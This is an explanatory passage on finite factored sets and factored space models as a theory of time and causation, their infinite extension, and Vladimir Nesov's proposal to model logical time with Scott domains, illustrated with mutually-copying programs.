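The 2024 paper restates finite factored sets as factored space models, in which independent background variables, or factors, determine everything else, and it calls the order structural time. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into such a model. Suppose the season affects whether it rains. The model has one factor for the season and four for the rain, one for whether it would rain in each season. The season's history contains only the season factor, while the rain's history contains all five factors, so the season comes first.

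They prove that one node is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when the first is strictly before the second in the model. The new order therefore agrees with Pearl's wherever Pearl's applies, and it also covers functions of the nodes. Some patterns of independence fit a factored space model but no causal graph with the same variables.

This solves the problem with temperature and particles, but it doesn't solve any problem about prediction. The paper mentions self-reference only in its closing discussion, as a more speculative use. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that systems which refer to themselves may have no separate levels of abstraction, and that a theory covering every level at once may help us understand them. If so, sorting descriptions into fixed layers, with all the rough ones first, would not be the way to remove the loops.

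The restriction to finite sets is another problem for mathematics, which has infinitely many statements. For example, in an endless series of coin tosses, the tosses after the tenth are enough to determine whether only finitely many land heads. So are the tosses after the millionth, or after any other point. No toss belongs to all of these sets, so there is no smallest set of factors and no history in the original sense. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) constructs a version of history for arbitrary collections of independent variables, including infinite ones. This removes a technical limit, but the construction still starts from independent variables, and nobody knows how to find those for logical facts.

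LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* lists several other posts that build on the theory, including an introduction in pictures, some toy examples and a reformulation.

### Time as growing information

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, suggested a different way to connect time with information. He thinks the order in decision problems comes from the process of solving them. A reasoner who has to satisfy several conditions at once works through the events in some order, often with limited time. The most relevant meaning of "later" may then be "having more detailed information about what a computation does".

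Computer scientists describe such information with Scott domains, named after the logician Dana Scott. A domain contains partial descriptions of a result, starting with "nothing known yet". One description comes before another if the second keeps everything in the first and may add more. For a program that prints the digits of pi, "3.1" comes before "3.14". Neither "3.1" nor "2.7" comes before the other, because they conflict.

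This order allows some circular definitions to have an answer. Suppose program A prints a 1 and then copies everything B prints, while B copies everything A prints. Each program's complete output depends on the other's. But we can start with nothing known about either and apply both definitions repeatedly:

| Step | Known output of A | Known output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | 1 | nothing |
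| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 |

Both outputs grow into an endless row of 1s. Each new digit depends only on digits we already have, so the order in which we find them doesn't loop, even though the complete outputs depend on each other. The method finds the answer that contains no more information than the definitions require.

For two copies of Mirror, the same method stays at "nothing known", just as the programs never return an answer. The method also stays there for a program that does the opposite of its own output, so the contradiction never arises. Unlike a factored set, a domain can describe a computation without representing its final output as if it could have been different.

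Nesov at first offered this as an impression about methods of calculation. In May 2022 he added that he now took it more seriously and that perhaps agents should be designed to reason in a way that fits logical time, but he did not work out a decision theory. A domain alone also does not describe influence between programs that never call each other. For two FairBots, it would describe separately how each search gathers information, but it would not show that either search depends on the other program's move.
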